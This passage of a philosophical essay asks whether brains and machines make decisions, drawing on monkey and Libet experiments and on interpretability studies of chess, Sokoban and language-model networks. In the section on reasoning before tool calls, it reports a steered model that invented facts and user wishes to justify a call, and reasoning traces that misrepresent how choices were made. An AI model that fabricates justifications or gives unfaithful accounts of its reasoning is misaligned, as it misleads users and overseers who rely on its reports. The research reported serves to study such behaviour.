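This does not answer Block's argument, which requires only that such a machine be possible. If deciding consisted in behaving well, even a machine too large to build would count as deciding. The size of the table shows that behaviour can be good evidence of deciding, much as List treats success with the intentional stance as evidence. But the size is evidence only against a complete table. A system could combine many smaller tables with rules of thumb, which would take far less room, and it might still not compare outcomes.

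New cases help rule out these smaller tables. If a device stores products only up to 12 times 12, it will fail when asked for 13 times 17. McCarthy's experiment with the ape and the baffles uses the same idea. An ape that guessed between the two directions would get all 32 of the new arrangements right only about once in four billion attempts. With language models, experimenters often can't tell which cases are new, because the training text may have included the question or one very like it. They can invent a game with rules that nobody has written down before, but a model may still succeed by relying on its similarity to familiar games.

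### Whether behaviour alone is inadequate

Kagan and colleagues argue more generally that behaviour cannot establish agency. They say that if we infer agency only from what a system does, a system that merely imitates an agent will count as an agent. They support this with three examples.

The best poker player at a table can lose because of bad cards, which is a good objection to judging skill by a single game. But a behavioural criterion can include what a system would do in other circumstances, and the player's skill would show over a thousand hands.

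Their second example is artificial agents that try to keep as many courses of action open as possible. These can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward, although they work differently. Kagan and colleagues report that the agents that keep their options open behave in far more varied ways. Equal scores can therefore hide different mechanisms, but an observer who looked at the behaviour itself could still tell the two kinds of agent apart. Block's table is a stronger case because it is designed to make no difference to behaviour.

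The third example is the thermostat, which some accounts based on capacities would count as an agent if it were complex enough. Kagan and colleagues reply that it only reacts, with no internal processes for evaluating alternatives. Their reply agrees with McCarthy's criterion, although an ordinary thermostat also fails a behavioural test, because it doesn't adapt when someone replaces the heater with a cooler.

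They propose to look instead at how a system processes information, and distinguish three classes. Class I systems react to each input and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states that carry information from the past, but always process information in the same way. Class III systems change how they process information as a result of their own activity. On this view, only Class III systems can be agents, though some of them may not be.

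The classes are less clear than they look, since Kagan and colleagues place one kind of on/off thermostat in Class I and another in Class II. The requirement also seems wrong for decisions. Samuel's checkers program adjusts its scoring as it learns, so with learning switched on it plausibly belongs in Class III. With learning switched off, it falls into a lower class, but it still generates moves, examines the replies and selects the move with the best score. If it decided on its moves before, it is hard to see why it would have stopped. Learning changes how a system will make later choices, but the system can weigh its present choice in exactly the same way without it.

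## What experiments on brains show about human decisions

A machine that looks up every action could pass any behavioural test, which is a reason to examine its internal processes too. People are the standard example of deciders, so a criterion for those processes would be a bad one if people failed it. Neuroscientists have recorded brain activity during very simple decisions and found patterns that look like weighing options and then settling on one. They disagree about whether this activity produces the choice.

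### Adding up evidence until there is enough

In the best-known experiment, a monkey watches a patch of dots on a screen. Most of the dots jump about at random, but some drift together to the left or the right. The monkey reports the direction by looking at a target on that side, and gets a reward if it is correct. The task gets harder as fewer dots drift together.

The usual explanation of how the monkey does this is the drift-diffusion model. Its central idea dates from the 1940s, when statisticians used it to choose between hypotheses and British codebreakers used it during the war. In *The Neurobiology of Decision-Making and Responsibility* (2012), the neuroscientist Michael Shadlen and the philosopher Adina Roskies explain how the model applies to the dots. The visual system supplies a stream of evidence, which other neurons add up. When the total reaches a certain level, called the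 bound, the monkey commits to a choice.

Suppose the bounds are at +6 for "right" and −6 for "left", and the first five readings are +2, −1, +3, −2 and +4. The running total goes 2, 1, 4, 2, 6, so the process ends at the fifth reading with "right". A single reading would be a poor guide because neurons are noisy. A neuron might fire 10 times when the monkey first sees a stimulus, then 6 and 17 times when it sees the same stimulus again. Averaging over many neurons reduces the noise only by a factor of about three, because the neurons share some of it.

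In continuous time, the total $x$ changes according to

$$dx = v\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

Here $v$ is the drift, or average strength of the evidence, $dW$ is a random disturbance, and $\sigma$ sets its size. If the total starts at 0, the bounds are at $+a$ and $-a$, and the upper bound is the correct answer, then:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2va/\sigma^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

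With $v = 1$, $a = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, and time in seconds, the model is right $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 88$ per cent of the time and takes $\tanh(1) = 0.76$ seconds on average. Changing the evidence or the bound gives:

| Drift $v$ | Bound $a$ | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 s |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 s |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 s |

Raising the bound makes the choice slower but more accurate, while stronger evidence makes it faster and more accurate. The last row has no evidence, so its mean time is the limit of the formula as $v$ approaches 0. The process still ends, because noise alone eventually moves the total to one of the bounds. The model therefore covers both choices based on evidence and arbitrary picking, which Mele counts as deciding.

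### Neurons that follow the total

Two areas of the monkey's brain seem to do what the model requires. In the middle temporal area (MT), part of the visual cortex, each neuron prefers one direction of motion and fires at a roughly constant rate while the dots move. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex, neurons linked to one of the targets fire faster as evidence for that target builds up and slower as evidence against it builds up. Shadlen and Roskies show recordings from 54 LIP neurons. Their average firing rate rose more steeply when the motion was stronger. But whenever the monkey chose the target linked to these neurons, the rate reached about the same level some 70 milliseconds before the eyes moved, as one would expect if the brain had a bound.

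If the dots disappear and the monkey must wait to respond, the MT neurons return to their normal rate, but the LIP neurons for the chosen target keep firing. Shadlen and Roskies regard this continued firing as, in effect, a plan to look at the target. A single area, LIP, thus seems to contain counterparts of weighing, settling and commitment.

But the task does not separate the two kinds of deciding that Holton distinguished. The monkey has to decide *that* the dots are moving right and decide *to* look right, and it expresses both with the same eye movement. *Sequential sensory and decision processing in posterior parietal cortex* argues that preparing the eye movement probably accounts for much of the rise in LIP activity. Experimenters have since used tasks in which the monkey responds with its arm, or can't know in advance which response it must make. According to *Effector-dependent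 neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions*, LIP neurons still reflected the monkey's judgement in such tasks. LIP therefore seems to do more than prepare eye movements, though that does not show that the rise in the original task was a judgement about the dots.

Brain activity can track a decision closely without contributing to it. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested this by temporarily silencing two areas of monkeys' brains, MT and LIP. Silencing MT badly impaired the monkeys' judgements of motion. Silencing LIP, whose activity matched the monkeys' choices much more closely, had no measurable effect on those judgements. In its account of the work, the University of Texas at Austin concluded that signals of this kind "may instead reflect secondary processes".

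Shadlen and other researchers later offered another explanation, that the brain compensates for the loss of LIP. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced LIP in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys, affecting about one and a half times as much tissue as earlier experiments had. This time the monkeys chose the target on the opposite side less often. In sessions with a clear bias, they were at first right only about 60 per cent of the time when that target was correct, compared with 80 to 100 per cent when the other target was correct. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by the five-hundredth, although the neurons were still silent. It was also weaker in later sessions in the three monkeys that received the same drug each time.

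Other parts of the brain had apparently taken over, though the experiment does not show which. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that an area can contribute to a decision without being necessary for it, so finding no effect after silencing it doesn't prove that it had no role. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim that LIP takes part in deciding harder to refute. Their result is more persuasive because it predicts an effect early in a session, and only if enough of the area is silent.

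A test of whether a system decides, based on what happens inside it, could require that something adds up the evidence and that the choice depends on the result. It should not require this to happen in a particular place in the brain, and it could be met even if different neurons do the work from one hour to the next. Similar caution applies to computers, because finding a signal in a network that matches its choices would not by itself show that the choices depend on that signal.

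### When a decision happens

The monkey experiments have a clear beginning, when the dots appear. In 1983, the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues instead studied movements that people made whenever they felt like it. Their paper, *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*, became the best-known evidence that the brain decides before the person does.

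In Libet's experiment, participants watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. They flexed a finger or wrist whenever they chose, then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements. When people had not planned the movement ahead, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before it, but the time they gave for first wanting to move was only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet inferred that the brain had initiated the act about a third of a second before the person was aware of it, although he thought the person could still veto it.

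If he was right, awareness came too late to determine the decision, which would support Moor's claim that deciding need not be conscious. Mele objects that the early activity might be an urge, or preparation for a possible decision, and that the experiment does not show that it was the decision.

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene went further in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement* (2012). They suggested that there may be no early event to identify. Their model is a relative of drift-diffusion in which the total leaks away:

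$$dx = (I - kx)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

Here $I$ is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to take part, and $k$ is the rate of the leak. If $I = 0.1$ and $k = 0.5$, the total hovers around $I/k = 0.2$. With a bound at 0.3, the push alone would never produce a movement. But if $\sigma = 0.1$, the total typically swings at random by about 0.1 in either direction, and eventually a swing takes it past the bound.

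Experimenters calculate the readiness potential by lining up recordings of many movements at the moment each movement began, then averaging them. Just before a movement, the total must have been rising towards the bound, or the movement wouldn't have happened then. The average therefore climbs smoothly even if the brain made no commitment half a second earlier. Similarly, if a share price moves at random and one averages the weeks before each record high, the average rises towards the record.

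Schurger and his colleagues also interrupted people with unpredictable clicks and asked them to respond as fast as they could. The quickest responses tended to follow a slow build-up of brain activity that had started before the click. Since people could not have been preparing for the clicks, this suggests that the activity drifts up and down all the time and that people respond faster when it is high.

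On this interpretation, the brain commits to moving when the total crosses the bound, close to the time people report wanting to move. The model's good fit removes the main reason for thinking that the brain had already decided when the build-up began. It doesn't prove that noise causes the whole build-up, because other processes could produce a similar curve. It also doesn't show that awareness is part of deciding, because awareness might follow soon after the crossing.

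Libet's task is also a poor model of most decisions, since the participants had no reason to prefer one moment to another. They had already decided to move at some point, and noise may have determined only the exact moment. A computer that had settled on a task and used a random number to time its start would do something similar, and few people would consider the random number to be its decision.

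### James's argument that there is no decider in the brain

The cognitive neuroscientist Thomas James thinks experiments like these encourage a mistaken picture, in which the brain first perceives, then decides and then acts. In *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (2025), he argues that sensory and motor processes influence each other continuously, with no separate decision stage in between. In the laboratory, the monkey can't affect what the dots do and must respond after seeing them, so its behaviour is bound to look like a sequence of stages.

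Other neuroscientists also doubt the orderly sequence. *No Central Executive?* (Chandrasekaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) contrasts recent findings with the classic picture of a one-way hierarchy of brain areas with distinct functions. *The brain starts making decisions before a person actually 'thinks' about it* (Brandao, 2026) notes that even early sensory areas may carry information about the coming choice.

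James's more radical claim is that decisions never cause actions. His argument is roughly this:

1. Only physical things can cause physical things, and actions are physical.
2. A decision is a private mental phenomenon, which is not physical.
3. So a decision cannot cause an action. Neural activity causes both, which makes the decision look like a cause.

He borrows Dennett's comparison with a centre of gravity. Nobody can move an object by first moving its centre of gravity, because the centre of gravity moves only when some part of the object does. Similarly, people say that a university called the police to a protest when its president made the call.

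Many physicalists would reject the second premise. They hold that a decision is a brain process, or consists in one, and that such a process can cause an action. The centre of gravity example supports them more than it supports James. When part of an object moves, the shift in its centre of gravity is not a further effect of the movement. If decisions are related to neural activity in this way, they aren't a second effect of that activity alongside the action. The university example would also rule out too much. If the university causes nothing because it is only a collection of people and buildings, then a neuron causes nothing either, because it is only a collection of molecules.

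James's other example is a robot with a few simple reflexes, such as turning towards a target it senses and backing away after a collision. In an ordinary room it just moves around. If its targets are mostly in alcoves along the walls, it starts to follow the walls, although nobody gave it a rule to do so. In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, James says the robot is not making decisions, because "there are no systems built into it to do that", though an observer might think it had chosen a strategy. He also says there that people's decisions do exist, as a helpful way of describing behaviour that the brain produces without any process of deciding.

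These statements are hard to reconcile. If deciding requires a built-in process, then on James's view people don't decide, but if "decides" only has to describe the behaviour well, the robot may decide too. He could answer that people privately experience deciding and the robot doesn't, but he gives a different reason. His stated reason would also give a computer running the drift-diffusion model a better claim to deciding than a person, because an engineer built into it a process for weighing options and settling on one.

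James may be right that the brain has no separate decider, but something in the brain could still decide, just as a committee can reach a decision without a chairman. *There Are Conscious and Unconscious Agendas in the Brain* similarly criticizes neuroscientists who deny human responsibility on the grounds that no location in the brain makes decisions, calling their argument "odd". James also limits his argument to simple tasks, excluding lengthy reasoning, so it does not cover someone who spends a week deciding whether to leave a job.

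### Whether the person, the brain or the neuron decides

Suppose an engineer connects a camera to a computer that runs the drift-diffusion model. The camera records the same dots the monkey sees, and the computer moves a robot arm left or right when its total reaches a bound. Whether the computer is making a decision depends partly on what the brain experiments found.

Shadlen and Roskies think they have found decisions, which they define as commitments to a proposition or plan. They hold that showing how people choose does not make choice an illusion. Most important to them are what they call policies, such as how high to set the bound, the amount of evidence required for a decision. In their example, Doctor A hurries and gets the diagnosis wrong, Doctor B takes her time and saves the patient, and Doctor C also takes his time but lets his patient bleed. B and C have the same policy, but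 it suits only B's situation. People can reasonably criticise A and C because doctors can learn when to hurry.

By this definition, the computer with the camera seems to make decisions, at least if it keeps to its plan after reaching a bound. But the bound is a policy the engineer set, much as Samuel set the thresholds at which his program stopped searching. A computer that raised its own bound after a series of mistakes would have more of the control that Shepherd looks for in a decider.

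In later work, Shadlen does not require decisions to be conscious. *Conscious and nonconscious thought* (Shadlen, 2026) describes a driver who eases the pressure on the brakes at a red light while absorbed in thought, and calls such adjustments decisions without awareness. He thinks they become conscious when the brain frames them as something it might report to another mind. His view agrees with Moor's about the absent-minded driver, but it depends on a broader definition of a decision than Mele's.

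The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think this way of talking is confused. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argue that only a whole person or animal can decide, and that it makes no sense to say that a brain or a neuron does. They call this error the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. In the same way, a clock tells the time but none of its cogwheels does. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, they hold that psychological words apply only to human beings and to what behaves like them.

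If they are right, LIP neurons may enable a monkey to decide, but recording them is not recording a decision. Similarly, the accumulating program would not decide anything, since it is only part of a machine. The whole machine would count as deciding only if it behaved sufficiently like a living creature, and moving an arm left or right is hardly enough. Their criterion is therefore closer to a behavioural one, and no discovery about the inside of a machine could satisfy it by itself.

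Bennett and Hacker's warning is useful when scientists explain a person's decision by saying that the person's brain decided, because that leaves the brain's decision unexplained. But it doesn't follow that parts can never do what wholes do. Dennett replied that a part of a person can have a reduced version of the person's abilities. Bennett and Hacker base their rule on how people ordinarily use words, and scientists sometimes have good reasons to extend a word's meaning.

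In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that biologists mean it literally when they say that neurons, fruit flies or bacteria decide or prefer something. One of her main examples is the drift-diffusion model, which researchers developed for human choices and then found also fits fruit flies choosing between two concentrations of an odour. The flies take longer to choose when the concentrations are closer together. If the same model explains both, she sees no reason to say that people really decide and flies only seem to.

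This would support the claim that the computer with the camera makes decisions, because the model applies to it exactly. But the equation also describes a speck of dust in a draughty corridor. The draught pushes the dust towards one wall, the air buffets it at random, and the two formulas give the chance that it hits that wall first and the average time it takes. The dust decides nothing, so fitting the equation can't be enough. Figdor can answer that the total must stand for evidence and that the result must guide what the system does. The fly's total presumably stands for the strength of the odour, while nothing in the corridor stands for anything. But then the equation alone doesn't settle whether a system makes decisions, and Searle would say that the computer's total stands for the direction of the dots only because the engineer uses it that way.

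Shadlen and Roskies compare the voltage across a neuron's membrane to a particle in random motion. The voltage wanders until it reaches a threshold, and then the neuron fires. If reaching a threshold were the same as deciding, every neuron would make a decision each time it fired, and a monkey's choice of target would contain a vast number of smaller decisions.

A fourth view is that the word "intention" doesn't name a single thing. Burnston's *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action* describes what he takes to be the standard theory in the philosophy of psychology, in which a reasoning system forms an intention, such as to grasp the ice cream, and passes it to the motor system. But that intention doesn't specify which grip to use, or whether the ice cream is in a cone or a bowl. Burnston thinks several possible actions instead compete in the perceptual and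 motor systems until one passes a threshold. When people have to start reaching before they know which of several targets is correct, their hands first move towards a point between the targets, as if the brain were preparing more than one movement.

In Burnston's theory, sentences that people say to themselves influence the competition without determining its result. Someone hesitating between tea and coffee while a queue grows behind them may take whichever they are thinking of, and only afterwards mention having slept badly. Burnston also cites evidence that people become less sensitive to new information once they have passed the threshold, which he compares to commitment. So the winning action, the lasting resistance to new evidence and the sentence that a person would report could each count as the intention, and they need not occur together. This is a problem for defining deciding as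 forming an intention, because the definition may pick out several events at different times.

The experiments Burnston relies on mostly test quick choices, and he admits it is still unclear how far the theory extends to long-term planning. If it does extend that far, asking whether the computer with the camera forms intentions is too crude. One action wins when the computer's total reaches a bound. It then resists new evidence only if the engineer made it stop watching the dots. It has no sentence to report, while a language model that books flights produces many, and someone would have to find out whether those sentences influence what it does.

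## What the inside of an artificial network shows

Researchers who want to know whether a language model's sentences influence its bookings can do things that neuroscientists cannot. They can read every number in an artificial network, change any of them, and run the network again from exactly the same state. The accounts of deciding suggest four things to look for:

- states that represent different courses of action, or their results
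- a process that compares them
- a state that settles the matter in favour of one
- an effect of that state on what the system does

For commitment, the settled state should also last long enough to guide later steps. A lookup table of actions fails the first criterion.

### Probes and interventions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer passes on a list of numbers, called activations, which may contain hundreds or thousands of entries for each word of a text or each square of a board. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict something from these numbers. A common kind multiplies each activation $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability:

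$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n)}}$$

Suppose a network has only two activations, and a probe with weights of 1 and −1 predicts whether the network will call a tool (an outside program such as a search engine). Activations of 3 and 1 give a weighted sum of 2 and a probability of 88 per cent. Activations of 1 and 2 give a weighted sum of −1 and a probability of 27 per cent.

In an intervention, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes accordingly. Suppose two activations average 3 and 1 when the network calls a tool, and 1 and 2 when it doesn't. The differences are +2 and −1. Adding them when the network would not have called a tool turns 1 and 2 into 3 and 1. If the network now calls one, it probably uses the information the probe found. This is called steering. Researchers can also delete a state or copy one in from another run.

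Interventions count for more than probes because a state can match a choice perfectly without contributing to it. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, explain what more it takes. One thing makes a difference to another if two conditions hold across relevantly similar situations:

1. Whenever the first is present, the second is present.
2. Whenever the first is absent, the second is absent.

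They illustrate this with a pigeon that has learned to peck at all red objects and nothing else. When it pecks at a crimson target, the target's redness makes the difference, not its specific shade, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet one.

The example is part of a reply to people who think, as James does, that neural activity leaves nothing for decisions to cause. The neuroscientist Richard Andersen and his colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys that were reaching for one of eight targets. From the recordings, a program predicted the right target 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The program relied on average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing produce the same average. The exact sequence, like crimson in the example, is therefore too specific to be what made the difference. The intention to reach for that target may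 be specific enough without being too specific.

Andersen's program was in effect a probe, so its success does not show that the intention meets the two conditions. Installing a state tests the first condition, and removing it tests the second. List uses the same two conditions to specify the causal control he requires for free will in AI.

Interventions can mislead too, since a strong enough one will disrupt any network. To control for this, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares the effect of steering a model between "yes" and "no" with that of steering it in a random direction. If disruption were enough to flip the answers, both kinds of steering should flip them about equally often.

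### Looking ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network is much like AlphaGo's and picks moves without a separate search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. If the network looks ahead, its representation of h4 should affect whether it moves the knight.

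The network keeps separate activations for each square. Jenner and colleagues ran it on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version that changed its preferred move, then copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original. In the tenth of 15 layers, copying the activations for the square of White's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding that square, the first move's square and the square they had altered, the most sensitive square in each puzzle produced an average drop of 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37.

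A component in layer 12 of the network often carries information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read White's second move from the network with 92 per cent accuracy. On a copy of the network with random weights, its accuracy was only 15 per cent, so the probe was not computing the moves itself.

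These results come close to meeting McCarthy's requirement that a selection depend on how an option would turn out. But weighing options requires at least two, and Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play. Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found evidence that the network processes information about several lines, and about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it does so varies greatly with the position. This does not establish that the network ranks the lines by their results.

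The puzzles also favoured look-ahead. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the square White had just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that the network's learned priors, its general expectations about good moves, can override its look-ahead. If so, finding look-ahead in a network does not establish that look-ahead produced any particular move, and someone would have to check that move separately.

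### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from rewards. Its designers had not given it an explicit model of what its moves would do. To count as planning, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

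For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the next box to leave it would go up, down, left or right, or whether no box would ever leave it. A second probe made the same kind of prediction about the network's own movements. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes that read the network's activations did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the network itself had done most of the route-finding.

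The routes changed as the network ran. In one example, it started on a direct route, which was blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues present such examples, which look like weighing, as qualitative evidence, and they do not measure how often a comparison of routes determines the choice. They did measure how well the plans predicted what the network went on to do. The predictions improved when they made the network stand still for five steps before its first move, although nothing on the board had changed. Unlike Samuel's program, the network must have carried unfinished work from one step to the next.

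Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the activations for "never" to squares on the short route, and the activations for one direction at the start of the long route. When they did this in the third layer, the network took the long route in 98.8 per cent of the levels that tested its own path and 80.6 per cent of those that tested the path of a box. With random activations of similar size, it did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. The 27.8 per cent figure varied enormously depending on which random activations were used, so the experiment with the boxes is more convincing.

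So the represented plan affects what the network does. It is less clear whether the plan amounts to a commitment, because the researchers put the "never" back at every step. If they had intervened only at the first step, the network might have continued on the long route or gone back to the short one.

### Selecting a word before writing the line

A language model produces its text piece by piece, but it can take account of what comes later when it selects a piece. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, possible rhymes were active in the network, and it wrote the line to end in "rabbit".

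That study was qualitative and covered one model. *What's the plan?* (2026) used simpler methods and found similar planning in other models. Steering could change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, across the models the paper tested.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, went on to exchange one planned word for another. They first had to find the activations that stand for each word. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in its activations $h_\ell$ would change the final layer, now or later in the text, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

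$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

From this they could work out which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to produce a given word at some point.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the line "The soldier marched into the night" to continue, the word "fight" was active before the model started the second line, which ended "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. Like an intention, the planned word guides the steps that lead up to it, though only for one line.

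In another of their experiments, closer to an everyday choice, the model read a series of past choices between A and B, ending with A. The prompt said whether the latest outcome had made the model happy or sad, and included an instruction to consider repeating or switching. Words such as "repeat" were active inside the network after a happy outcome, and words such as "switch" after a sad one, although both strategies appeared in every prompt. When the researchers swapped these internal states, the happy prompt produced B and the sad prompt produced A. The states therefore settle which action the model takes, and they meet both of List and Menzies's conditions, at least for this pair of prompts. But the rule is so simple that the model could have followed it without comparing what A and B would lead to.

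A state that represented an option would affect the answers to more than one question, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether they had simply planted an answer. They exchanged France for China inside the model and asked about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answers for China. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the same sort of exchange produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled its strength. The success rate is modest, but a stored answer to one question would not have affected the others at all.

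The same paper gives an example of information that a network contains but does not use for every task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" was readable in its activations whatever they asked it to do. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the activations changed the model's answer when they asked it to name the language. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A researcher who had only read the activations would have concluded that the model used the same state in all three tasks.

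### Whether the choice comes before the reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, and they appear to use this text to weigh their options and then settle on one. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do this when choosing whether to call a tool. It tested two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of questions, When2Call and BFCL.

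Researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, using its activations just before the first word of reasoning. Given one case in which the model went on to call a tool and one in which it did not, the best probes scored the first higher over 90 per cent of the time. The choice became harder to predict early in the reasoning, but was almost perfectly predictable by the end. The predictions from before and after the reasoning agreed in more than 80 per cent of cases.

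This does not yet show that the model had decided. If a user asks for the weather and a weather tool is available, the activations will probably reflect that the tool fits the request, and a probe could predict the call from that alone. Mele made a similar objection to Libet. The remaining cases, up to a fifth of the total, also count against the view that the reasoning is just for show, because the verdict changed in them.

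Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool, with 100 cases for each direction. At the strongest settings, the choice changed this often:

| Model and test questions | From tool to no tool | From no tool to tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| The same, without written reasoning | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| The same, without written reasoning | 20% | 27% |
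| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so general disruption does not explain the effect. But both of List and Menzies's conditions have exceptions, possibly because an average difference between two groups of cases does not closely match the model's state on a particular occasion.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers took the steering direction from the moment before the reasoning but kept applying it while the model reasoned. They showed that this direction influences the choice, but not that the choice was complete before the reasoning began. The table even suggests that the reasoning contributes to the choice, because Qwen3 was easier to steer when it reasoned in writing. Each sentence it wrote while being steered may have pushed it further.

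The reasoning was often a poor account of what had happened. A user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3 explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it wrote that the tool was for volume but that this might be how to play the song, and it set the volume to 100. Two other language models judged how the reasoning had changed. On When2Call, their judgments agreed in 58 cases where Qwen3 had switched to calling a tool, and in 53 of these they found that it had invented facts or user wishes to support the call. A booking agent's written comparison of flights could also be a poor account of how it chose one.

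Other studies from 2026 give different kinds of evidence for the same view. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes answers that come before the written reasoning and are unaffected by it, even when the reasoning is sound. It also cites research that found a sharp "commitment boundary" partway through the reasoning, after which further steps have no effect on the answer. That would mean the model really is settling on an answer during the earlier steps. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction for the answer from a model's activations. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23, 38 or 55 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the task. The direction evidently matters, though removing it could also cause wrong answers by damaging the model, without making it select a different answer.

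### How long a choice lasts

Several of these papers use the word "commitment" for something briefer than what philosophers of action mean by it. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), a model commits when its preference among a fixed set of answers becomes stable. If the probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no" goes from 55 per cent to 48, 62, 70 and 81, it has committed to "yes" at the third reading. In the terms used for human decisions, this is settling. The commitment ends when the model answers, whereas a person who has decided on the noon flight still intends to take it while packing.

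*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) studies something closer to what philosophers mean by a decision, because its agents work through a task in several steps. At the third step, the researchers told some agents to commit to a strategy, state it and follow it through. Accuracy tended to be slightly lower on the questions where this instruction had the most effect, so commitment did not mean that an agent was right. The paper describes its analysis as statistical and does not claim to have found a mechanism.

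A better test would start after a booking agent has named a flight and before it has paid. Researchers could look for a state that makes the agent ignore small savings on other flights, then remove it. If the agent started comparing flights again, and stopped when they restored the state, that state would function as an intention. None of these studies ran such a test, so they haven't shown lasting commitment inside a network.

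A decision may also be held in the text a model has written, where a search of its activations could miss it. A language model that has written "I will book the noon flight" could work out each step afresh and still stick to the plan, because it rereads the plan each time. The right way to test this would be to delete the sentence and see whether the model still follows the plan. People also use notes to keep to their plans, though they can usually remember a decision for a few minutes without one.

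There is a little evidence about control. The Sokoban network does not control how long it deliberates, because its designers fixed the number of rounds of calculation before each move. Language models that reason in writing do end the reasoning themselves. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3 away from calling a tool it would otherwise have called, it usually wrote more before acting. In one case it wrote almost three times as much, considering whether "Pleasanton" needed a state after it, and in the end did not make the call. The length of its deliberation responded to a conflict, as Shepherd's account would suggest, but the response was not obviously skilful.

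### Whether "decision" is only the researcher's label

An interpretivist can accept all these experiments and still deny that they have found decisions that exist independently of interpreters. The activations are numbers, and a researcher called some of them a decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues call the direction they found a decision, a "latent propensity" and the model's "latent action intent". In a person, these are three different things. Someone can have a propensity to eat cake without intending to, and can intend to open a door without having decided to.

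Researchers also make choices when using these tools. Gurnee and colleagues describe activations as combinations of directions for words, but there are more words than dimensions, so the same activations can be broken down in many ways. They limit the number of words in a combination, usually to 25 or fewer, and call this limit "somewhat arbitrary". Their method is also biased towards concepts with a single entry in the vocabulary. If the state that settled a booking had no such entry, a related word could appear in the list instead.

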